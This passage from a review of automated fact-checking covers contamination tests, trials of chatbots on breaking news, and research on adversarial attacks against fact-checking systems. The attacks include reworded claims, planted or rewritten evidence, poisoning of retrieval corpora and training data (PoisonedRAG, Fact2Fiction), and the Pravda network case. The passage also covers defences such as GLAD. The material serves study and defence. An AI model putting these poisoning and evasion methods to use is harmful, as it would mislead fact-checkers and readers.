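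Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove the remembered outcomes. They trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal numbers for each claim and its evidence, and measured how much those numbers added to the evidence in predicting a summary of what later happened. Reducing the classifier's representation from eight numbers to two cut this added predictive power from 0.168 to 0.046 (1 is perfect prediction), while macro-F1 fell from 0.607 to 0.577. A training penalty aimed directly at the outcome information reduced it less for the same loss of accuracy. The measurement is imprecise because 41% of the summaries contained verdict words or negations, which partly revealed the label.

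### Claims from after the cutoff

A more direct solution is to keep collecting new claims. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) collected 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations for *VeriTaS*, and plan to add more every quarter until at least the end of 2028. They report that models do worse on claims made after their knowledge cutoffs. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) found a similar drop for questions about recent facts, and adding retrieval closed only part of the gap. But, as with any chronological split, the newer claims may differ from the older ones in other ways, and not all earlier studies found a sudden drop at the cutoff.

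He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, questioned whether claims from after the cutoff are new to a model. They collected 901 English claims that professional organisations had checked in the last three months of 2025. They looked in six models for contamination, meaning prior knowledge of the evidence or answer for a test claim.

Each model wrote a fact-checking article about the claim from memory. GPT-4o mini then extracted the statements of evidence from that article and from the professional one. A program paired the statements one to one so as to make their total similarity as high as possible, and divided the total by the number of professional statements:

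$$s = \frac{1}{|E|}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(\tilde{e},\,e)\, \in\, M} f(\tilde{e}, e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of professional statements, $M$ is a possible pairing, and $f$ is the similarity between a model's statement $\tilde{e}$ and a professional one $e$. If a professional article contains four statements whose best matches have similarities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 2.6/4, or 0.65. If the model produced nothing to match the last statement, the score would be 2.1/4, or about 0.53.

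He and colleagues calculated the score with three measures of similarity, one based on shared wording and two on embeddings. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it passed a threshold of 0.25 on the wording measure and 0.6 on both embedding measures. This flagged between 17% and 29% of the claims, depending on the model. On 180 claims that two people had also labelled, the embedding measures agreed with the people only 76% and 82% of the time, and the researchers had used those same claims to choose the threshold.

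They then put each model into the search agent DEFAME and compared its verdicts on flagged and unflagged claims. The last column gives macro-F1 on a controlled set of 154 claims that none of the three measures flagged for any of the six models:

| Model | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, not flagged | Macro-F1, controlled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
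| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1% | 61.2% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3% | 57.5% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The paper emphasises the largest inflation, a gap of 11.34 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash. This is the difference in accuracy between flagged claims and the rest, so it is much larger than the effect on accuracy across the whole collection. Qwen3.5, for example, was right about 74.6% of its flagged claims and 63.7% of the rest, or about 66.9% overall, so the flagged claims raised its overall accuracy by about three points. The effect was smaller for the other five models, and for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

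Even the gap between the groups may not be due to memory. A claim about a well-known law is easier to settle than a new rumour because the web has more good pages about the law, whether or not the model has memorised it. He and colleagues show that the two groups are similar in topic and style, but not that they are equally difficult. They also found that two of the models changed search direction less often on flagged claims. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.89 changes per claim, compared with 1.24 on the rest. Memorised information may have guided these searches, or they may have succeeded quickly because the evidence was easy to find.

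Every model scored below 56% on the controlled set, which is probably the most useful result for anyone who wants to use such a system on unfamiliar news. Always answering "refuted" would have been right for 68% of those claims, a higher accuracy than any model reached, though its macro-F1 would have been only 27%. The set contains just 19 supported claims, and macro-F1 gives them a third of the weight, so small differences between the models mean little. He and colleagues describe no limit on the dates of the pages that DEFAME could read, so the systems may have scored this low even with help from later reports.

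### Old facts and new claims

Many of the flagged claims were new only in their wording. One, from November 2025, said that Ronald Reagan had signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. Another said that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which Scarborough did in 2022. A model could have learned both facts years before anyone checked the claims. The table offers some support for this explanation. GPT-4o mini had more claims flagged than GPT-5.2, although its knowledge cutoff is October 2023 and GPT-5.2's is August 2025. If the flags had come mainly from training on news of the events themselves, GPT-5.2 should have had more of them.

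He and colleagues treat this knowledge as a flaw in the test because it lets a model skip the search that the test is meant to measure. This is reasonable for comparing retrievers, but professional fact-checkers also know things before they start work, and nobody would discount their verdicts for that. Prior knowledge is an unfair advantage only if it wasn't available when the claim appeared. A model that learned of the 1986 law before August 2025 had no unfair advantage in November, but a model that judges a claim from 2020 after reading the fact-check does. The method used by He and colleagues doesn't separate these two cases on older collections such as AVeriTeC.

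General knowledge can help a model judge many claims about events it has no information about. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used 240 invented claims about eight events that were new to its model, such as the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. It classed 122 of the claims as ones that general knowledge could help to judge and 108 as ones that the model had no basis for judging. The share with no basis was between 55% and 63% for events such as the bridge collapse and the Paris Olympics, but only 17% for the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum, which was the subject of familiar conspiracy theories. A test that excluded every claim that general knowledge could help to judge would be harder than real fact-checking.

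Old facts can still mislead a checker. He et al. give the example of a claim that Barron Trump, the president's youngest son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. They say that two old facts, his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 for senators, refute it. Those facts show that he couldn't serve, but people can announce campaigns for offices they aren't eligible to hold, so a checker would still have to find out whether he had announced one.

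Correct answers can also become wrong when facts change. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes an experiment in which the charity asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Most answers were reliable, but some gave outdated information as current. According to the Turkish outlet TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek's chatbot said on 15 September that Keir Starmer was still Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

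A fair test would therefore include claims that older facts can settle, but score them separately from claims that need new evidence. The first score would show how well a system handles recycled claims, which make up a good part of a newsroom's work, and the second would show how well it handles new events. The system should have to name a source for both kinds of claim, because readers can't otherwise check whether a fact it learned in training is still current.

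### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

In February 2026, Full Fact began a trial that comes close to the conditions of breaking news. Its reporters put a neutral question about a claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini just before publishing a fact-check of it, then asked again after publication. In the first five months, they identified 39 major errors.

Grok, for instance, treated a Manchester council's notice about a lease as evidence of preparations for "Number 10 North" before Andy Burnham's election as an MP. When asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then invented similar interventions by King Charles and cited fake news articles. Many of the other errors concerned pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair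 flight.

The error rate behind the 39 errors is unknown because Full Fact doesn't report the total number of questions. Its later page about the project, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, mentions only "dozens of major errors". If reporters had put 30 claims to all five models, 39 wrong answers would be 26% of 150, but if they had put 150 claims, the rate would be about 5% of 750. The rate would also depend on whether a mistake that three models shared counts once or three times. Full Fact had already chosen to investigate these claims, so even a known rate would not apply to everything people ask a chatbot about the news.

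After publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected their answers about a picture of burning ambulances and a story about the commentator Katie Hopkins. A researcher who ran the test a week later would have recorded these answers as successes, although the models had only found what a professional had just supplied. Two Gemini models still described fake pictures of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

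Some changes may have been due to chance, since chatbots can answer the same question differently from day to day. Asking a second set of models only after publication, or repeating each question several times beforehand, would help separate the article's effect from ordinary variation.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the model links to social media posts instead of the image files. The links matter for claims about pictures, because a model that can't open a post has to guess what it shows. Google said that the trial had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the claims were "consistently debunked" when it tried them on the Gemini website. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how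 Gemini would have answered before the fact-checks were published.

Chatbots performed better in a test with a known number of questions, but the conditions were easier. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all of them rejected the premise. Some of the stories were months old at the time of the test, and NewsGuard had documents debunking them, so the test measures how chatbots handle recent news more than how they handle the first hours of an event.

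The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a less favourable result from a start-up, Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The company used its own AI model to grade the answers, so that figure needs an independent check. It also covers election questions in general, not only those about breaking stories. Researchers have begun to test systems on more recent material, including one, RealTiCheck, on claims less than 24 hours old.

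For a claim that is only hours old, the safest answer will often be that there isn't enough evidence yet. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) presents EASE, a system in which one component searches for evidence, a second assesses whether there is enough, and a third uses the evidence to give a verdict only if there is. This should prevent some of the confident mistakes that Full Fact recorded, but it depends on recognising weak evidence, which the systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition often failed to do.

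## Claims and evidence altered to mislead a checker

Fact-checking systems make errors on new subjects and breaking news. Someone who wants a false claim to pass, or a true one to fail, can cause similar errors on purpose. Liu and colleagues found 53 such attacks in the research literature. Of these, 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence, and 2 produce claims and evidence together.

### What an attacker controls and knows

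Anyone who writes a post controls its wording, so the claim is the easiest part to alter. To alter the evidence, an attacker must add text to the collection that the retriever searches, which is hard on a closely watched Wikipedia page but easy on the open web. A propagandist can do both by posting a claim and publishing a page that supports it.

The two paired attacks in the survey serve more to test models than to imitate what a propagandist would do. One is the symmetric test set that Schuster and colleagues wrote for FEVER, and the other uses GPT-4 to write similar pairs in Chinese. On GPT-4's pairs, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 57.8% for a Chinese version of the transformer DeBERTa and from 85.6% to 65.2% for GPT-4-Turbo, which suggests that both models had relied partly on cues in the original dataset.

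Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's parameters and calculate which change would affect the verdict most. One with black-box access can only submit claims and see the answers, and one with no access has to guess, perhaps after practising on a similar system. Most attacks on claims assume black-box access, which anyone has when a newsroom puts a free checking tool online. Liu and colleagues consider white-box attacks on verifiers underexplored. Many fact-checking systems now use language models that anyone can download, so published results may understate what a well-informed attacker could do.

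The main classes of attack exploit different weaknesses:

| What changes | Example | Why the system errs |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Swapped letters | The model splits the word into unfamiliar pieces |
| Names | "Harvard University" becomes "university" | The retriever loses its best search term |
| Wording | "Created" becomes "established" | The claim no longer matches the evidence or familiar training claims |
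| Numbers and dates | "In 2001" becomes "4 years before 2005" | The answer requires a calculation |
| Combined facts | A film's title plus a detail about its director | The retriever has to find a second page |
| Added evidence | An invented article supports the claim | The verifier assumes that its sources are reliable |
| Damaged evidence | A rewritten page omits the decisive phrase | The verifier finds too little to settle the claim |

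Automatic rewriting often produces claims that are no longer valid tests. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tested several kinds of rewriting on six systems built for FEVER. They used hand-written rules to turn the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", which is also false. They also tried rules learned from a model's mistakes, and a program that swapped words for synonyms and then translated the sentence into another language and back.

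| Claims | Error rate | Valid claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unaltered | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Rules learned from a model's mistakes | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Paraphrasing program | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The error rate counts a correct verdict as an error if the system failed to find the evidence for it. Potency is again the product of the first two columns, and Thorne and colleagues estimated the share of valid claims by reading about 100 of each kind. The paraphrasing program caused the most errors, but two thirds of its claims were ungrammatical or had the wrong label, so many of those errors were probably reasonable responses to faulty claims. Its low potency doesn't mean that paraphrase is harmless, because the score doesn't separately measure how well the valid third of the claims worked.

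### The FEVER 2.0 contest

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-stage contest that the same researchers ran in 2019. Builders submitted systems for checking claims against Wikipedia, breakers wrote claims to defeat those systems, and fixers tried to repair the weaknesses the claims exposed. Breakers had only black-box access to the eight systems. They could submit 50 claims twice a day and see how well each system scored.

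The contest scored systems with the FEVER score, the share of claims that get the right verdict and, where the verdict needs it, complete evidence. Resilience is the average FEVER score on the breakers' claims, with more weight for breakers whose claims were more often valid. Every system did much worse on the breakers' claims. DOMLIN, the best on ordinary claims, fell from 68.5% to 35.8%. Papelo, an older transformer system, was seventh out of eight on ordinary claims with 57.4% but had the highest resilience, 37.3%. The leading systems had similar resilience, but the results give little reason to expect the system that does best on ordinary claims to be the most robust.

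These are the averages over the eight systems for most of the attacks:

| Attack | Correct verdict | Correct verdict with evidence | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from several pages | 51.6% | 31.5% | 130 |
| Dates from several pages | 24.5% | 8.3% | 24 |
| Reworded dates | 34.2% | 27.5% | 94 |
| Replaced words | 29.1% | 28.9% | 71 |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 42.5% | 38.3% | 50 |
| Comparisons of areas | 16.1% | 0.0% | 38 |
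| Claims written by GPT-2 | 40.6% | 38.1% | 44 |
| Paraphrase in borrowed terms | 43.1% | 0.0% | 9 |

The area comparisons were true claims about the relative sizes of geographic regions. No sentence in Wikipedia stated these comparisons, so a system had to combine several facts to check them. The attack was meant to make systems answer "not enough evidence", and the systems chose the correct verdict less often than random guessing would. Liu and colleagues attribute such zero scores to failed retrieval alone, but most verdicts on the comparisons were also wrong.

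The most successful breaker, TMLab, used GPT-2 to write claims that combined material from two linked Wikipedia pages. These claims had a potency of 66.8%, compared with 49.7% for those made with the organisers' hand-written rules. This was an early sign that language models could reduce the work of creating attacks, though people still had to supply the labels and evidence.

### Combined facts and the attempt to repair them

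Christopher Hidey and colleagues at Columbia University wrote the largest set of attacks in the contest, which they describe in *DeSePtion*. They wanted claims that posed the same difficulties as real political statements. In FEVER's development data, 83% of the supported and refuted claims needed only one piece of evidence. An earlier system of theirs retrieved all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, but for only 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed three or more.

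One of their claims is that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state". To check this, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, find that he died in 1841 and that Indiana became a state in 1816, and infer from "lived long enough to see" that it must compare the dates. Searching for the words of the claim doesn't produce Harrison's name, so a system that searches only once may not find his page.

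Hidey's team was also the only one to enter the repair stage. It trained a network to choose pages and sentences in sequence, so that each choice could depend on the earlier ones. It also added a simple calculator for dates. For the claim that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic was part of the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009", the program adds the numbers to get 2012, compares the result with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, and refutes the claim. The repairs had mixed results on the team's own attacks:

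| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined by "and" | 17.0% | 40.7% |
| An added detail that Wikipedia can't confirm | 48.0% | 80.0% |
| Reworded dates | 31.0% | 53.5% |
| Ambiguous names | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Replaced words | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Facts from several pages | 55.8% | 33.7% |
| Dates from several pages | 3.3% | 3.3% |

On claims that needed evidence from several pages, the repaired system found complete evidence 45% of the time, up from 29%, but gave fewer correct verdicts. The old system must often have reached the right verdict without the evidence to justify it. Hidey's team suspects that its model was learning patterns in the claims or labels instead of comparing claims with evidence, in which case better retrieval wouldn't help much.

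Across the whole contest, the repairs raised the system's resilience only slightly, from 32.9% to 36.6%, even though the team had written many of the attacks itself. The team also warned that a pipeline may need a separate repair for each type of attack, and attackers can switch to another type. Liu and colleagues counted published defences against only 13 of the 53 attacks in 2025, and the comparison of areas was not among the 13.

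### Small edits and language models

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested whether minor edits to FEVER claims mislead large language models, which have seen far more varied text than the systems of 2019. According to Liu and colleagues, the study used 17 kinds of edit, and all the models tested, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 7B, were vulnerable. Llama 3 had the highest attack success rates, while Gemma coped best when it had few or no worked examples. Mistral did better when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

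Typing errors, phonetic spellings and tautologies were among the most damaging changes. A tautology is a statement that is true whatever the facts, such as "true is true", so adding one to a claim can't change the correct verdict. A model that changes its answer has therefore responded to something other than the claim's content. Adding a tautology is a cleaner test than paraphrasing, which may slightly change the claim's meaning. The tested models are small by the standards of 2026, and the leading commercial models may respond differently to the same edits.

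*AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) traces a shift in attacks from changing single words to fluent rewrites by language models. A spelling checker can undo many typing errors, but it doesn't help against a fluent rewrite, which has no misspellings to correct. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites claims to mislead language models with web search. The attacker can change only the claim, not the model or the web pages, as is also true of someone writing a post.

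Rewording a claim with no intent to mislead can also cause problems, as Kim and colleagues' conversational claims did. A newsroom that tests its system on ordinary variations in wording will therefore find some of the weaknesses an attacker could exploit, without having to devise attacks.

### Planted and damaged evidence

An attacker who can't make a false claim sound true may be able to fabricate evidence for it. In evidence poisoning, the attacker plants false documents where a retriever will find them or where they will enter a model's training data. Most verifiers judge only whether the evidence agrees with the claim, so they can accept a fluent fabrication as support.

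In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) used the news-writing model Grover to generate articles from the claims in FEVER and added them to the evidence collection. The fact-checking systems' performance fell by about 40%. When the researchers instead added ordinary news pages from the web that contained keywords from the claims, performance fell by only about 3%, although the collection had grown to 74 million documents.

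The synthetic articles did more harm because each addressed a specific claim. Few people publish false articles about the subjects of FEVER's claims, such as the release date of a film, so the web pages rarely contradicted the right answer. Du, Bosselut and Manning expect a smaller gap on contentious subjects, where people already publish opposing accounts. The 3% therefore isn't a good estimate of how much existing misinformation would harm a system that checks political claims.

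Claims with the correct verdict "not enough evidence" were especially vulnerable because there was no sound article to contradict a planted one. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych identified the same weakness with real misinformation, which often appears before anyone has published a correction.

In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) studied hiding evidence as well as planting it. They varied how much of the training data the attacker had and whether the attacker could see inside the retriever and verifier. According to Liu and colleagues, one of Abdelnabi and Fritz's methods fine-tuned GPT-2 to write sentences supporting a claim. Even with only 10% of the training data, this method did more damage than the Grover approach because its sentences were more direct. Training on more data made the text more varied and less misleading, so withholding data from attackers might offer little protection.

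Abdelnabi and Fritz hid evidence by rewriting reliable pages without the phrases that showed whether a claim was true. The altered page still looks normal, but a verifier that reads it tends to answer "not enough evidence". They also hid text from the software in ways that left it looking the same to a person. A reviewer who opened the page would see good evidence and might not understand why the system had missed it.

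More capable checkers also give attackers more to exploit. Liu and colleagues' 2025 attack, Fact2Fiction, targets agents that split a claim into smaller questions. It imitates the split and uses the agent's published justification to decide what false evidence to write. It succeeded against two leading agents, including DEFAME. Withholding justifications would make this attack harder, but it would be a serious loss to readers, whom they help to check verdicts.

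### Poisoning the evidence used in training

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tests planted evidence on two collections of real web reports, using two embedding retrievers and a DeBERTa verifier. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims, three possible verdicts and about 248,000 sentences of evidence. LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims, six possible verdicts and about 627,000 sentences of evidence.

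Researchers had the language model Gemma 3 write five false sentences for each training claim. To push towards the wrong verdict, the sentences denied true claims, supported false ones, and expressed one-sided certainty about partly true ones. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to pay for its contractors' sick leave during the pandemic, and the planted sentences cited supposed company statements and audits that denied it. Planted sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC collection and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW.

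Qazi and colleagues then measured how many of the retrieved sentences were planted. If $E_k(c)$ is the set of $k$ sentences retrieved for claim $c$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of planted sentences and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of training claims, the share of retrieved slots that planted text fills is

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{k\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{T}} \big|E_k(c) \cap \mathcal{A}\big|.$$

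These are the results with ten retrieved sentences per claim:

| Collection | Retriever | Slots filled by planted text | F1 before | Relative loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC | Nomic | 6.8% | 0.58 | 8.0% |
| RAWFC | Qwen | 17.4% | 0.62 | 12.3% |
| LIAR-RAW | Nomic | 33.0% | 0.28 | 39.0% |
| LIAR-RAW | Qwen | 35.2% | 0.28 | 46.9% |

A share of 35.2% is about 3.5 of the top ten slots. If most of those sentences were written for the claim being checked, about 70% of the planted sentences reached the top ten. The planted sentences' share of the whole collection is a poor guide to the danger, because an attacker only has to compete with the few sound pages that are relevant to one claim.

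Qazi and colleagues' counts give about 62 sound sentences for each training claim in LIAR-RAW and about 154 in RAWFC, which suggests that five planted sentences face less relevant competition in LIAR-RAW. They argue instead that the high share on LIAR-RAW is more significant because its larger collection offers more competition.

The 46.9% relative loss is a fall in F1 from 0.28 to 0.15, in a system that already performed poorly. Choosing at random among six equally common verdicts would score about 0.17, so poisoning seems to have removed nearly all of the system's small advantage over guessing. The largest relative loss on RAWFC was 15.2%, with three retrieved sentences.

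These attack figures come from single training runs, and some of them are erratic. With the Nomic retriever on RAWFC, planted text made up 9.9% of the retrieved sentences when the system retrieved five and 6.8% when it retrieved ten, yet F1 fell by only 1.1% with five sentences and by 8.0% with ten. Qazi and colleagues repeated the training five times for their later tests of defences. The average fall in F1 on LIAR-RAW was 48–50%, which confirms the large effect there. On RAWFC it was about 7%, not much more than the ordinary variation between runs.

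The main limitation is that the researchers poisoned only the evidence used in training, and tested the verifier with evidence from the clean collection. The 35.2% therefore describes what the verifier learned from, and doesn't show how often a working system would retrieve a planted page when checking a claim.

The damage came from training, where the verifier was given the true claim about Amazon with sentences denying it, but with the label still "true". From many such examples, it could learn to treat denials as a sign of truth or to ignore evidence, and it would then misjudge new claims even with sound evidence. To do this to a real system, an attacker would need to know roughly which claims its builders would train on and how those claims were labelled. A page that misleads a system during a live check is a different threat, and the experiment can't show whether it would do more or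 less harm.

Other research suggests the live threat is serious, at least outside fact-checking. Qazi and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that planted five passages for each target question and made GPT-4 give the attacker's answer 90–99% of the time. They also cite work showing that an attacker could get malicious content into large web collections, including copies of Wikipedia, for less than $60.

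### How GLAD filters the evidence

Qazi and colleagues also built a defence, GLAD, which retrieves 20 sentences of evidence and passes the ten least suspicious to the verifier. It gives each sentence a suspicion score that combines two signals.

The first signal is coherence. A planted sentence has to resemble the claim, or the retriever will not find it, but it contradicts the sound evidence. GLAD's designers therefore expect it to sit slightly apart from the other retrieved sentences. If $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$ and $k$ is the number retrieved, its coherence $h_i$ is its average similarity to the others:

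$$h_i = \frac{\sum_{m \neq i}\cos(\mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{u}_m)}{k-1}.$$

GLAD subtracts this from 1 to get a suspicion score, so that a sentence unlike its neighbours scores high.

The lexical signal uses words instead of embeddings. GLAD represents each sentence by its TF-IDF weights and sorts the 20 sentences into three clusters with similar vocabulary. It assumes that the largest cluster contains the legitimate evidence. A sentence becomes more suspicious if its vocabulary is far from the centre of that cluster, or if its own cluster is small:

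$$S_i = 0.6\,d_i + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{n_i}{k}\right).$$

$d_i$ is the sentence's distance from the centre of the largest cluster, and $n_i$ is the size of its own cluster. A sentence at distance 0.3 in a cluster of 13 scores 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32, and one at distance 0.8 in a cluster of 2 scores 0.48 + 0.36 = 0.84. GLAD rescales both signals to 0–1 within the 20 sentences and averages them.

The averages over five runs were:

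| Collection | Retriever | F1, clean | F1, poisoned | F1, with GLAD | Planted sentences removed | Lost F1 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC | Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 85% | 139% |
| RAWFC | Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 86% | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW | Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 72% | 73% |
| LIAR-RAW | Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 70% | 80% |

GLAD removed between 70% and 86% of the planted sentences, but it discards half of the sentences it retrieves, so random discarding would remove about 50%. It also loses a lot of sound evidence. If 5 of 20 retrieved sentences are false and GLAD removes 4 of them, it discards 6 sound ones as well. This loss did little harm in the tests, where GLAD changed F1 on clean collections by no more than 0.012, less than the variation between runs.

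Removing more planted text didn't always restore more accuracy. On RAWFC with the Qwen retriever, an older defence called TrustRAG removed 72% of the planted sentences and recovered 73% of the lost F1. The coherence signal alone removed 78% but recovered only 43%. A filter can remove many false sentences and still discard the sound ones the verifier needed most. The 139% in the table is a measurement artifact, because the original loss was so small that ordinary variation between runs could exceed it. The LIAR-RAW results are better evidence that GLAD works.

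The lexical signal was harmful by itself. It removed only 17–27% of the planted sentences, fewer than discarding sentences at random would, and in one case F1 fell well below the undefended system's. Yet adding it to the coherence signal raised detection in all four settings. The two signals probably misjudge different sentences, so a genuine sentence that scores badly on one can score well on the other.

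Qazi and colleagues point out that a single language model wrote all the false sentences, and that the attack was not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew how GLAD works could try to make false sentences fit in better. A large language model used as the verifier instead of DeBERTa might detect contradictions between passages, but it might also follow instructions hidden in a planted page, which a simple classifier can't do.

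### When planted pages are the majority

GLAD treats agreement as a sign of honesty, and this fails if most of the retrieved pages are false. Suppose that two sound sentences have a similarity of 0.8, two planted sentences also have 0.8, and a sound and a planted one have 0.5. With 16 sound sentences and 4 planted ones, the coherence of a sound sentence is

$$\frac{15 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.5}{19} \approx 0.74,$$

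and that of a planted one is about 0.55, so the filter works. With 8 sound sentences and 12 planted ones, the figures are 0.61 for the sound sentences and 0.67 for the planted ones. A filter that used coherence alone would discard all 8 sound sentences and 2 of the planted ones, and the verifier would receive nothing but false evidence.

The lexical signal might not help, because planted sentences might form the largest cluster. Qazi and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem, since they wrote only five false sentences per claim and GLAD retrieved 20. A rumour that nobody has yet debunked could easily produce a false majority, as could a network of websites that publishes the same story many times.

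### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of evidence poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, so the organisation suggested in early 2025 that the network might be publishing mainly for programs that collect text for language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

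NewsGuard tested this in March 2025 by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. It worded each question in three ways, including one that imitated a person trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the explanation later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, only 5% repeated false claims and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. They argued that chatbots refer to these sites when reliable pages are missing, known as a data void, and not because anyone has manipulated the models.

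The rates of repetition differ widely, at a third and 5%, but the tests used different questions. NewsGuard asked about stories it knew the network had promoted, and worded some questions in ways that invited a false answer. A chatbot that repeats a story also may not have found it on the network, which mostly copies material available elsewhere. Links to the network are better evidence of the source, and their rates were much closer, at about 12% of answers in NewsGuard's test and 8% in Alyukov and colleagues'.

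The two explanations are also compatible, since seeding describes what the network's operators intend and a data void explains why a chatbot would use their pages. Someone can deliberately publish where reliable sources are scarce. The Grover experiment offers some support for this combination, because planted articles were especially harmful for claims on which the collection had no evidence. But the experiment used a small, closed collection and doesn't show that the Pravda network has succeeded in the same way.

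Links also do not establish that the network has influenced a model's training, because a chatbot with web search can find a page minutes after publication without having been trained on it. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help distinguish the effects of search from those of training. If the false answers disappeared, search results would be the likely cause. If they remained, training would be a better explanation, though the model could have learned the story from the outlets that the network copies.

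The remedy depends on how the false stories reach chatbots. If chatbots find the Pravda network's pages through search, their makers can block known sites, and fact-checkers can publish reliable pages on neglected subjects. In Full Fact's trial, several chatbots corrected their answers after a fact-check appeared, which gives some reason to expect that publishing such pages would work, although the errors in the trial did not involve the Pravda network. If the false stories are already in the training data, new pages will help mainly when the chatbot searches. In either case, a system shouldn't treat 150 copies of one article as 150 sources that agree. Tracing the copies to their origin would leave one claim from an interested party, which a professional fact-checker would try to confirm elsewhere.

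## Detecting synthetic and miscaptioned images, audio and video

When a claim rests on a photograph or recording, a checker has to establish both whether someone generated or altered the file with software and whether it shows what the caption says. A genuine photograph or recording can still have a false caption. In Full Fact's trial of chatbots, for example, Grok wrongly identified a real 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv under Iranian missile attack.

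An edited photograph can also show a real event. During the 2026 Scottish election campaign, the Scottish National Party edited a photograph of its leader, John Swinney, to lighten a billboard. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reports that the edit left distortions and that some people doubted the picture, although the event was real. A detector that flagged the photograph as altered would have been correct, but the flag would have wrongly suggested that the event was fake.

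Often both the picture and the caption are false. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes a Facebook post that showed Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, with a dog that was supposedly one of 47 he had rescued by buying a shelter. AI had generated the picture, but a checker could refute the story without knowing that, just by finding out whether Farage had bought a shelter.

In *COVE*, Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025) call images taken out of context the most prevalent form of misinformation combining pictures and text. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes them as the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. They are easy to produce because a propagandist only has to write a new caption.

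### How a professional traces a picture

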